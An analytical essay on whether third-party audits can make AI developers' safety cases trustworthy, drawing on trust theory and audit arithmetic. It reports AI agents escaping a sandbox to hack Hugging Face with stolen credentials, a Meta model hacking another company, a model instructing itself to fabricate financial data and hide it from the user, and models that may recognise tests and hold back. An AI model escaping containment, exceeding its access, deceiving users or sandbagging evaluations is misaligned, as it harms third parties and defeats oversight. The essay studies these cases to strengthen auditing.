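# Whether third-party audits can establish trust in AI developers' safety cases

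## What is a safety case, and what does a third-party audit of one involve?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and someone else, usually a regulator, reads it before deciding whether the work may go ahead. British nuclear operators adopted the practice in the 1960s, and offshore oil, the railways and military aviation later followed. Since about 2024, developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have begun to present the safety of their systems in this form or promised to do so. The closest document they now publish is the risk report, in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are.

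In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer checks the developer's claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Most people with a stake in the answer cannot check the claims themselves, because much of the evidence consists of test results, training records and security arrangements that the company keeps private. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full description of how a company contains a dangerous model would help anyone who wanted to defeat the containment.

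### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence gives sufficient reason to think the developer has met the objectives. Engineers often call an objective a "claim". The scope of the claim and the assumptions behind it are also important parts of a case, though they are easy to overlook.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and claims that it cannot, working alone, break into a company's computer network. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe in this respect because it lacks the skill to do the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a full version for cyberattacks. Here is a shorter one with invented numbers.

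The developer's claim covers only this version of the model, used with the tools that ordinary customers get, against networks with ordinary defences. It excludes the model's successor and any copy that someone might steal and retrain.

The developer needs an argument that connects laboratory tests to that claim. An intruder has to find a way in, gain administrator access, move to other machines and copy data out. The developer can't test the model on every network, so it picks practice tasks that stand in for these steps and makes them somewhat easier than the real thing. The developer then argues that a model that fails the easier tasks will also fail on real networks.

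The evidence might be that the developer ran the model 300 times on practice networks and it never got through. At the customary 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that the model's success rate on these tasks is below about 1 per cent, because a model with a 1 per cent success rate would still fail all 300 independent runs about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.049). Whether that justifies the word "cannot" depends on how many people will try. At a 1 per cent success rate, 69 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

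All of this assumes that the 300 runs drew out the model's full ability. They may not have if testers gave the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, and a more patient attacker could then get further with the same model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* cites a paper titled *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The runs may also miss the model's full ability if it recognises that it is under test and behaves differently. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, recommends that developers track whether their models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). In either case, 3,000 failures in the same kind of test would reveal no more about the model's full ability than 300.

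A safety case puts the developer's argument in writing, so a critic can at least find its weak points. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and described the aim as a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that puts a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible and expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

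*Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments, but that these were unlikely to remain the main kind in the long run. Once a model can break into networks, its developer has to make the harder argument that isolation, monitoring and other safeguards will stop the model from using that skill. OpenAI was in this position by the summer of 2026.

### From reactors to AI laboratories

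Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and treat it as a document that its owners keep up to date throughout a system's life. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to a regulator, and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Britain's railways got similar rules in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence came to require safety cases for military systems, including aircraft. The reasoning was much the same each time. A regulator who prescribes every valve and signal will always lag behind the engineers, so the law requires the operator to show that it understands its own hazards.

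The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, defined a safety case for AI in terms that closely follow a British defence standard. Anthropic adopted the institute's definition, which requires the developer to offer "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A British offshore operator must satisfy a regulator that can reject its safety case, but AI developers mostly judge their own, and few laws so far require them to give outside auditors access.

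*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, moves some way towards the older industries' approach. It says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed.) This proposal is a little weaker than a demand for safety cases. OpenAI would "ideally" like the documentation to reach that standard, calls the safety case an "aspirational north star", and concedes that the complexity added by each new level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training and not, as The Indian Express noted, a model's use inside the company or its release to customers.

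By 18 November, OpenAI had written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before advancing from one stage to the next. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had assessed the September guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). He thought that carrying them out in full would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice, but doubted that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about arguments that rely on listing risks. Such an argument can address every hazard the developer has thought of and still miss one.

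### Who checks, and against what

Nearly all the checks in OpenAI's guidelines are internal. Several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of a run should answer for the case in their performance reviews. An internal advisory group may then review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviewers know the system better than any outsider will, and their check may be a good one, but auditors call it a first-party check because the reviewers all belong to the organisation whose claims they are checking.

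In a second-party check, a customer or business partner does the checking. A bank, for example, might test a model before connecting it to the bank's accounts. The bank has good reason to examine the risks to itself thoroughly, but much less reason to ask what the developer's unreleased models might do to a stranger's computers during training. It also has no obligation to tell the public what it finds.

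The third party neither builds the system nor buys it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thezvi reported that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and described their work as "complementing our safety cases". Not all outside scrutiny is an audit. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July intrusion at Hugging Face, it was reconstructing an incident, not judging a safety case against stated criteria.

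*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how to audit a frontier AI developer. The auditor would examine the whole organisation as well as individual models, because a system the company never releases can still cause harm. The company would give the auditor access to non-public material, including model internals, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The auditor should be free to choose the tests and measures, since an auditor who only reruns the company's preferred tests will miss whatever those tests miss. The company could correct factual errors before the auditor reports, but it could not steer the conclusion. The audit report would state its scope, its reasoning and how confident readers can be in the result. It should expire when its underlying assumptions stop holding, which can happen within days for an AI system. According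 to the paper, most outside assessments at the time used only public information and products that anyone could buy.

An auditor can also review the same safety case for either compliance or adequacy. In the example of the model that supposedly cannot break into networks, suppose the developer's policy requires 300 test runs and forbids release if the model succeeds more than once. In a compliance review, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests and what the results were. In an adequacy review, the auditor asks whether 300 runs on easy practice networks are enough to keep the risk acceptable, and whether the policy's threshold for release is sensible. A developer can follow all of its rules and still be unsafe, because the rules it wrote may be too weak. Compliance is also much easier to check than adequacy, so both the auditor and the developer have a motive to settle for a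 compliance review.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Most of this tests compliance, and the comparison with best practice comes closest to testing whether the company's practices are adequate. But even the best practice in an industry may not be good enough. OpenAI came close to admitting this in September 2026, when it wrote that the AI industry had not solved alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026).

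### Why the developer's word is in doubt

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues used the record of other industries to argue against letting AI companies go on "checking their own homework". Since July, there has also been a record from the AI industry itself.

OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Agents running on those models, meaning models that act through software tools with little human direction, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to OpenAI's account as relayed in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California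 Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The complaint also reports OpenAI's position that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This may be the worst detail for anyone assessing a safety case, because a developer that can no longer argue that its models are incapable of serious harm has to rely on containment and monitoring, and here the containment failed and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

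OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It paused some of its research right afterwards and rebuilt parts of its testing environment. By November, it had written that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI, have disclosed or confirmed breaches by their own models. Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had reached the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press item carried by SHOOTonline. On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six further cases. In one, a model had left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, Hürriyet Daily News reported. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases don't indicate how often such things happen.

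On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition, which in California law includes misleading the public. He alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. His allegations concern both compliance and adequacy. He claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and also that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He is asking the court to order changes, strip OpenAI of any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

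The complaint also contains a figure that has travelled widely: OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents that the company itself reported, and they do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out. Bonta says that OpenAI has refused to give details of the full set and has answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, a state with legal powers of compulsion has struggled to see the records that an auditor would need. (A company may well show more to an auditor it has invited than to an official who is preparing to sue it.)

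OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address its models' misbehaviour, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. He told the Associated Press that the steps included detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. As reported, he did not address the charge that OpenAI had broken its own policies in either statement. California pleads its allegations on "information and belief", and no court has ruled on any of them.

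The doubt about the developer's word remains whatever the verdict. Even if OpenAI wins and all its assurances were sincere, a safety case it wrote in June 2026 that relied on its sandbox would have been wrong, and an honest company would have signed it. Much of what outsiders know about these failures, including the figure of 80, comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, which are better evidence of its candour than of its control. An auditor would therefore have to catch honest mistakes as well as lies, while knowing far less than the developer. Can an audit under those conditions show that a safety case is sound? If so, will the public, who can check the auditor no better than they can check the developer, have good reason to believe it?

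## What does it mean for trust to move from a developer to an auditor?

Suppose an auditor passes a developer's safety case. Someone who has read neither the case nor its evidence hears this and concludes that the model is probably safe. They used to depend on the developer's word and now depend on the auditor's, though they still depend on the developer a little because it supplies the records the auditor works from. Their belief is better supported than before only if the auditor can tell sound safety cases from unsound ones and would say so when it finds an unsound one.

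### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argues that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. She calls the usual goal of increasing trust "a stupid aim". People deserve trust in a given matter if they are competent, honest and reliable in it, so they may deserve it in one matter but not in another. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), which contains excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, gives the example of a parent who trusts a schoolteacher to teach arithmetic but not citizenship. Similarly, a person might reasonably trust an AI developer to report its test results accurately, but not to decide whether those results make a model safe to release.

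Trust is warranted when it matches the trustworthiness of whoever receives it, so people can trust too much or too little. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites the professionals who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused their children the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Audits of safety cases could go wrong in both ways. People who believe an unsound case run a risk they would otherwise have refused, while developers have little reason to write a good case if people dismiss every one.

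A rise in public trust would therefore be poor evidence that audits were working. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill objects to opinion polls because they measure how people feel about a type of institution, not whether it deserves that feeling. Advertisers can use that information, but it hardly helps someone deciding whom to trust.

According to O'Neill, an audit gives the audited organisation a reason to behave well, because a bad report would harm it, and gives outsiders evidence for deciding whether to trust the organisation. An audit can do one without the other. For example, a demanding auditor might pressure a developer into improving containment but write a report that no outsider could follow. O'Neill doesn't think the solution is to reserve the audit for experts and give everyone else publicity ("audit for the professionals, PR for the punters").

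### When accountability damages the work

O'Neill spent much of the Reith Lectures criticising the targets, records and inspections that governments had added to British public services over the previous two decades. Michael Power called this growth the "audit explosion". O'Neill thought many of these demands harmed the work they were meant to improve.

A government that wants good teaching can't easily measure it, so it counts exam passes and publishes a league table. A school can climb the table by teaching better or by switching to an exam board that sets easier papers. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by concentrating on certain procedures, even if other patients need treatment more urgently. O'Neill said the police faced such demanding procedures for preparing each case that they brought fewer criminals to court. Staff in these institutions did what the system rewarded, and the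 public blamed them for it.

If an auditor counts test runs, the developer would be similarly tempted to do many easy runs of the same kind and neglect the harder question of whether the model detects that it is being tested.

O'Neill also suggested that this accountability had failed to restore public trust and might have damaged it, but her evidence for this is weaker. She pointed out that reported mistrust rose as accountability grew. But in the same lectures she argued that such reports are unreliable, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. If polls can't show that trust fell, they can't show that accountability reduced it. She could answer that she was judging the reforms by their own promise to restore trust. A former inspector, in BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002), disagreed with her outright and defended the culture of accountability.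 O'Neill's examples from schools and hospitals are stronger evidence, because they don't rest on polls.

She wanted "intelligent accountability" instead. An organisation would have some freedom to run itself in a way that suits its work, within a framework of financial and other reporting. It would explain its successes and failures to people with enough time and experience to weigh the evidence, and they would report their own judgement rather than a score on standard indicators. For an AI developer, that would be closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance review.

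O'Neill's argument for expert judgement over box-ticking seems to apply fully to AI developers, but her argument for self-government applies much less. She was defending nurses, teachers and police officers, who she thought had good aims that their targets obstructed. An AI developer has investors and competitors as well as good intentions, and a developer whose agents have already broken into another company is badly placed to ask to govern itself.

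### Trusting a stranger's endorsement

The woman who heard about the pass has never met the auditor. In *Trust and Power* (1979), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguishes personal trust, which grows out of familiarity and past dealings, from system trust, which people place in institutions. A patient may trust her doctor personally, but she trusts the laboratory that analyses her blood only as part of a medical system. Trust in an auditor would nearly always be system trust. If the woman thinks about it at all, she believes that audits have enforced standards and that a firm that approved safety cases indiscriminately would eventually get caught.

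Luhmann held that trust presupposes an awareness of risk and that confidence does not, as the sociologist Anthony Giddens explains in a passage quoted in *trust and risk giddens and luhmann* (2017). On that definition, many people who use a chatbot have confidence in it rather than trust, because they don't think about the risk. An audit can help them judge whether to trust it only once they do.

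*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) explains that complex societies depend on this sort of arrangement because people hand money, authority or responsibility to strangers who have skills or access they lack. Few passengers could check an aeroplane before boarding it. Investors rely on outside auditors partly because a company that opened its books to everyone would reveal its trade secrets to competitors. AI developers keep much of their evidence private for a similar reason, so financial auditing is a natural precedent.

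Trust in one organisation can also spread to another without much thought. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) defines trust transfer as basing initial trust in an unknown party on its relationship with a party one already trusts. *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites* (Stewart, 1999) derived the idea from cognitive balance theory, which holds that people try to keep their attitudes to connected things consistent. If someone trusts an auditor that endorses a developer she distrusts, her attitudes conflict. She can resolve the conflict by trusting the developer more or by trusting the auditor less, so an auditor that passes a company that people distrust may lose their trust instead of increasing their trust in the company.

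A person can go through this process without learning whether the developer is trustworthy. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) found that people said they were more willing to buy from a shopping site that showed a picture of a building, which linked the site in their minds with ordinary shops. A real shop is some evidence that a business won't suddenly disappear, but anyone can post a picture. Outside endorsements do not reliably persuade people, though. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* reports that the seals that outside bodies award to web businesses did little to build consumers' initial trust.

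Shapiro describes a type of share fraud that exploits trust transfer. The promoters tell investors that a company with a name like "Fidelity Fiduciary Guaranteed Trust Insurance, Inc." will insure their money. The insurer has no assets, its logo looks much like that of the federal agency that insures bank deposits, and the promoters or their associates often run it. The trick works on investors cautious enough to want protection. An auditor under a developer's control could reassure cautious people about an AI model in the same way.

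### Who audits the auditor?

If the public needs an auditor because it can't check the developer, it seems to need a second auditor to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. Shapiro thinks something like this regress really happens. She calls auditors, inspectors, regulators and insurers "guardians of trust", and other people have to trust them in turn. When one guardian fails, people usually put another above it, a habit she compares to throwing good money after bad. "So who guards the guardians? Trust does," she writes. Each new layer costs something and gives somebody else the chance to be careless or corrupt. Still, she concedes that people seldom take the many chances these arrangements give them to abuse trust, and she leaves open why.

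O'Neill agrees that there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians. People need trust only where they lack proof, so trust never comes with a guarantee. But she thinks people can still place trust well if they can trace a claim to its source and run some checks on that source. Her easy example is a weather forecast, which people can compare with the actual weather without understanding meteorology.

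One way to end the chain of auditors may be to give people something they can check without the expertise of those they are checking. For a safety case, a second team might repeat a sample of the auditor's tests and publish both sets of results side by side. Readers who couldn't have run the tests themselves could then see whether the results agreed.

Punishment is another way to end the regress of who checks the checker. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, quotes David Hume's advice to design a constitution as though every man were a knave. Even a knave will read a safety case carefully if he could lose his licence or end up in court for signing a bad one. The penalty may also be a loss of reputation. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that a community keeps its institutions honest through the same social pressure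 that keeps its members honest, so that "The guarded guard the guardians." This should work best where members can see what the guardians do, but hardly anyone can see how an AI auditor reached its conclusion.

### What a pass is worth

A hypothetical example illustrates how much passing an audit should change a person's confidence in a safety case. Before any audit, if 800 of 1,000 cases are sound, a person should be 80 per cent confident that a case picked at random is sound.

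A strong auditor passes 760 of the 800 sound cases (95 per cent) and 40 of the 200 unsound ones (20 per cent). That makes 800 passes, 760 of them for sound cases, so a pass should raise confidence that a case is sound to 95 per cent. The auditor refuses the other 200 cases, of which only 40 are sound, so a refusal should lower confidence to 20 per cent. The audit is useful, but one pass in twenty still goes to an unsound case, which may be far too many for a model that could do catastrophic harm.

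A weak auditor also passes 760 of the sound cases, but it passes 160 of the 200 unsound ones, so its pass raises confidence that a case is sound only to 83 per cent (760 out of 920). Because both auditors pass the same number of sound cases, a developer with a sound case has no reason to prefer either, while one that suspects its case is unsound has an incentive to choose the weak auditor.

Suppose the public can't tell which auditor it has and thinks both equally likely. On average, 760 sound cases and 100 unsound ones will pass, so a pass should give 88 per cent confidence. The strong auditor has done the same work as before, but nearly half the benefit is lost because nobody can tell that it is the strong one.

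People would be slow to learn from experience which auditor is strong. Suppose that one unsound case in 50 leads to a failure that outsiders notice. Over 1,000 cases, the strong auditor's 40 mistakes would produce about one visible failure and the weak auditor's 160 about three, which is a small difference after so many audits. So if reputation and punishment are to stop the regress, somebody probably has to test the auditor's work directly instead of waiting for a disaster to expose its mistakes.

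A developer can also weaken a strong audit by trying several auditors. If a developer submits its case to up to three strong auditors, who judge independently, and stops at the first pass and publishes only that, almost every sound case will get through. The probability that at least one of the three would pass an unsound case is 1 minus 0.8 cubed, or about 49 per cent, so about 98 of the 200 unsound cases get through as well. A reader who sees a published pass should then have 89 per cent confidence in the case, although none of the auditors has done anything wrong. If the developer had to publish the refusals too, a reader who saw a pass after two refusals should have only about 7 per cent confidence in the case.

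All these calculations assume that the strong auditor catches 80 per cent of the unsound cases it receives, which may be too high. The developer has presumably already fixed the flaws it could find, so the remaining flaws are the ones its methods miss. An auditor who uses the same tests and trained in the same laboratories will tend to miss them too.

Suppose that half of the unsound cases have a flaw of this kind, perhaps because the model recognises every test that anyone knows how to build. These 100 cases look sound to the auditor, so it passes 95 of them, along with 20 of the other 100. A reader can then be only 87 per cent confident that a case passed by a strong auditor is sound, instead of 95, or 84 per cent if the developer has shopped around. Hiring more auditors helps little. If three strong auditors made unrelated mistakes and all passed a case, a reader could be more than 99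 per cent confident in it. If none of them can detect this kind of flaw, three passes justify only 89 per cent confidence, and a hundred more would not raise that figure.

### Six conditions for warranted trust

These arguments suggest six conditions an audit must meet before the public has good reason to rely on it. The list is tentative, and the record of real audits may show that some conditions matter more than others.

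1. The auditor is competent enough to recognise an unsound case. Shapiro works with a lower standard, on which a professional is competent if she has followed the basic procedures of her job, and she notes that an audit can meet it and still miss a fraud. An auditor of safety cases could likewise complete every step on its checklist and pass the wrong case.

2. The auditor is independent of the developer, in its methods as well as its interests. An accounting firm that gets half its revenue from one client, as some did when Shapiro wrote, has an obvious reason to be lenient. An auditor with no financial tie at all can still share the developer's blind spots.

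3. The auditor has sufficient access. A brilliant auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to show will pass many of the cases that a weak auditor would. Shapiro observes that watchdogs acting for the public rarely get inside the organisations they watch, and have to infer what goes on there.

4. The auditor is free to report bad news, and a refusal becomes public even if the developer would prefer to try someone else. When the company under examination pays for the examination, Shapiro writes, a negative report usually means the end of the business relationship.

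5. An auditor that passes an unsound case through carelessness or dishonesty suffers for it. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the fees from a grateful client, and someone has to be looking for bad audits.

6. The public can understand the report. O'Neill calls an expert's intelligible summary "proxy evidence", because it stands in for evidence too complicated for most people to judge. Her example of failure is the medical consent form, which can be so complex that the doctor gets a signature and protection from liability while the patient learns almost nothing about the treatment.

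It is hard to meet all six conditions at once. Shapiro points out that rules against conflicts of interest, such as rotating staff or stopping people from moving between public and private jobs, also deprive the checkers of experience, information and access. In AI, many of the people best able to find a flaw in a safety case have worked for a developer or hope to. Plain language can also mislead. O'Neill complains that school league tables are easy to read only because they treat a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other, and a one-line verdict on a safety case could hide assumptions at least as doubtful. Even an auditor who met all six conditions could pass a case with a flaw that nobody yet knows how to find.

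## What can an auditor check in an AI safety case?

An auditor with enough skill and access can check roughly six things in a safety case: whether the documents are complete, the developer ran its tests as described, repeating the tests gives similar results, other methods agree, the conclusion follows from the evidence, and the assumptions behind the conclusion still hold. An auditor could apply these checks to a developer's claim that its model cannot break into real networks because it failed all 300 attempts to break into practice ones.

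### Checking the records and the tests

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts what a reviewer might examine into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company plans to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts its policies into practice. Operational sources include staff interviews and meetings that the reviewer sits in on. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves. Missing documents are hard to spot because the auditor has to know they should exist.

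An auditor can use charts and written procedures to work out which records to request. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking for omissions by sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and accounting for the company's computing power. If a tenth of its chips were busy in March and there is no record of what they were running, the company may have a model that the auditor doesn't know about.

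To check that the developer ran its tests as described, the auditor needs the full logs and, ideally, interviews with the people who ran them. The developer could leave runs out of a summary. For example, a model with a 1 per cent success rate has a 5 per cent chance of failing all 300 runs in a batch, but if the developer runs ten batches and reports only the one with the fewest successes, the chance that it shows no successes rises to about 40 per cent. Interviews can reveal such omissions. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, though they may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

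Much of what an auditor can check is whether the developer complied with its own policy. Homewood and colleagues describe methods for this kind of review, one of which turns each promise in the policy into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. Their mock example breaks a promise to keep the safety case accurate after release into five controls, including two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting about the case after each release. None of the five tests whether the original case was right. In the most minimal review they describe, the reviewer reads only structural sources and the company announces only that a review took place, so the public would learn almost nothing. The most comprehensive review uses all four tiers of sources and ends in a published summary.

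The auditor can also rerun the developer's tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the industry body's member AI developers, counts replication as a type of "confirmation", a check of the developer's own tests and reasoning. The auditor needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, but can use an ordinary interface without looking inside the model. Replication often reveals scoring errors or shows that slightly rewording a prompt changes the result.

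Repeating the developer's test is less useful in close cases. A model with a true success rate of 0.3 per cent would fail all 300 runs about 41 per cent of the time and succeed at least twice about 23 per cent of the time. If the developer's policy forbids release after more than one success, the developer could easily get a result that permits release and the auditor one that forbids it, even though both tested honestly and the model never changed. The auditor would need many more runs to resolve the disagreement, and on realistic tasks each run can be expensive.

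Replicating a test also repeats any mistake in its design, so in a methodology review the auditor asks whether the test measures what the developer says it measures. The Frontier Model Forum cites "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model hunts for data hidden on a practice system. A model that succeeds might be able to attack real systems, or it might only be good at puzzles. The auditor needs the test specifications and expert knowledge of hacking for this review, but not access to the model.

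The forum uses "robustness" for a check of the same safety claims by different methods, including deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. (Its remaining category, "supplementation", means that outside experts help the developer with its own testing. This may well improve a safety case, but it isn't an audit of one.) How far an auditor can get with other methods depends on access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

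- With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The developer may supply a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that the evaluator can tell a model that can't from one that won't.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator sees some of the model's internal states and can retrain it on chosen data, which is called fine-tuning. The evaluator may also see the probability the model assigned to each word, and so estimate the chance of a rare response without waiting for it to turn up.
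- With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which methods of this kind uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had missed entirely.

If a fine-tuned copy of the model broke into a practice network on its fifth attempt, the 300 failures would be much less reassuring. The developer could reply that its claim covers only the model it sells. The auditor would then have to judge whether fine-tuning had taught the model a new skill or brought out one it already had.

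### Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?

An auditor who accepts every test result may still reject the safety case because its reasoning is flawed. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, the reviewer traces the reasoning from the results to the claim and looks for unstated assumptions, circular arguments and places where the developer treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The reviewer can do most of this from documents, but the forum concedes that documents describe the intended design and may not match the system as it runs.

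Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases themselves encourage bad reasoning. She was an expert consultant to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In a 2014 mailing-list post headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she recalled that many people at the time were suggesting that safety cases would solve the industry's troubles. She studied them and came out against a safety-case regime for the United States. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) sets out her argument. The first objection in her post is confirmation bias. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and someone whose job is to show that a system is safe has a conclusion in mind before looking at the evidence.

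Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement", and the comparison is weak evidence about safety cases unless it accounts for how dangerous drilling is anyway. Her point about confirmation bias is harder to dismiss. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

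Authors sometimes overcome the bias. In another mailing-list post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer describes writing a safety case for an emergency door release on passenger trains. An inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, so he expected to show that it made the train safer. The evidence showed instead that the train would be safer overall with the device removed or disabled. This is one honest engineer's account, and he admits that an author can ignore unfavourable evidence.

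In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that the people who write and review a safety case search for "defeaters", reasons the argument could be wrong. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't break into networks because it failed to break into practice ones, but the practice networks may have had no employees for the model to trick into handing over a password. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's log of the model breaking into a network. The developer must either show that a proposed defeater fails or change the system or the case to deal with it, and record what it did.

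They also recommend writing a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. The search for doubts ends when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts can remain if someone has examined and deliberately accepted them.

Evidence deserves weight, on their account, only if it helps to tell the claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares P(e|c), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with P(e|¬c), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

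(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

A score near 1 means strong evidence and a score near 0 means almost none. A model that cannot break into networks is certain to fail all 300 runs, so P(e|c) is 1. If the alternative is a model with a 1 per cent success rate, P(e|¬c) is about 0.05 and the evidence scores 0.91. If the alternative is instead a capable model that recognises practice networks and holds back, with a 95 per cent chance of failing all 300 runs, the same evidence scores about 0.03. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally advise putting numbers on such judgements, and think "low", "medium" or "high" will often do. But to make even a rough estimate, the auditor has to ask which alternative the developer had in mind.

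This answers much of Leveson's objection, though that depends on who searches for defeaters. A developer can fill a register with weak defeaters and refute them all. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but observe that they usually arrive when the case is nearly finished. An auditor who finds a serious defeater a week before release will meet considerable resistance.

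### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident a reader should be in such a claim by applying the methods of Assurance 2.0 to the published template for a cyberattack inability argument.

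Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment, a reader would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the power 7 is 0.952. With 95 per cent confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment would fall to 70 per cent. A complete safety case has many more components, and if it had 50, a reader would need to be about 99.9 per cent confident in each to be 95 per cent confident in the case. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find such levels very hard to reach, especially where the argument depends on judgements about the future.

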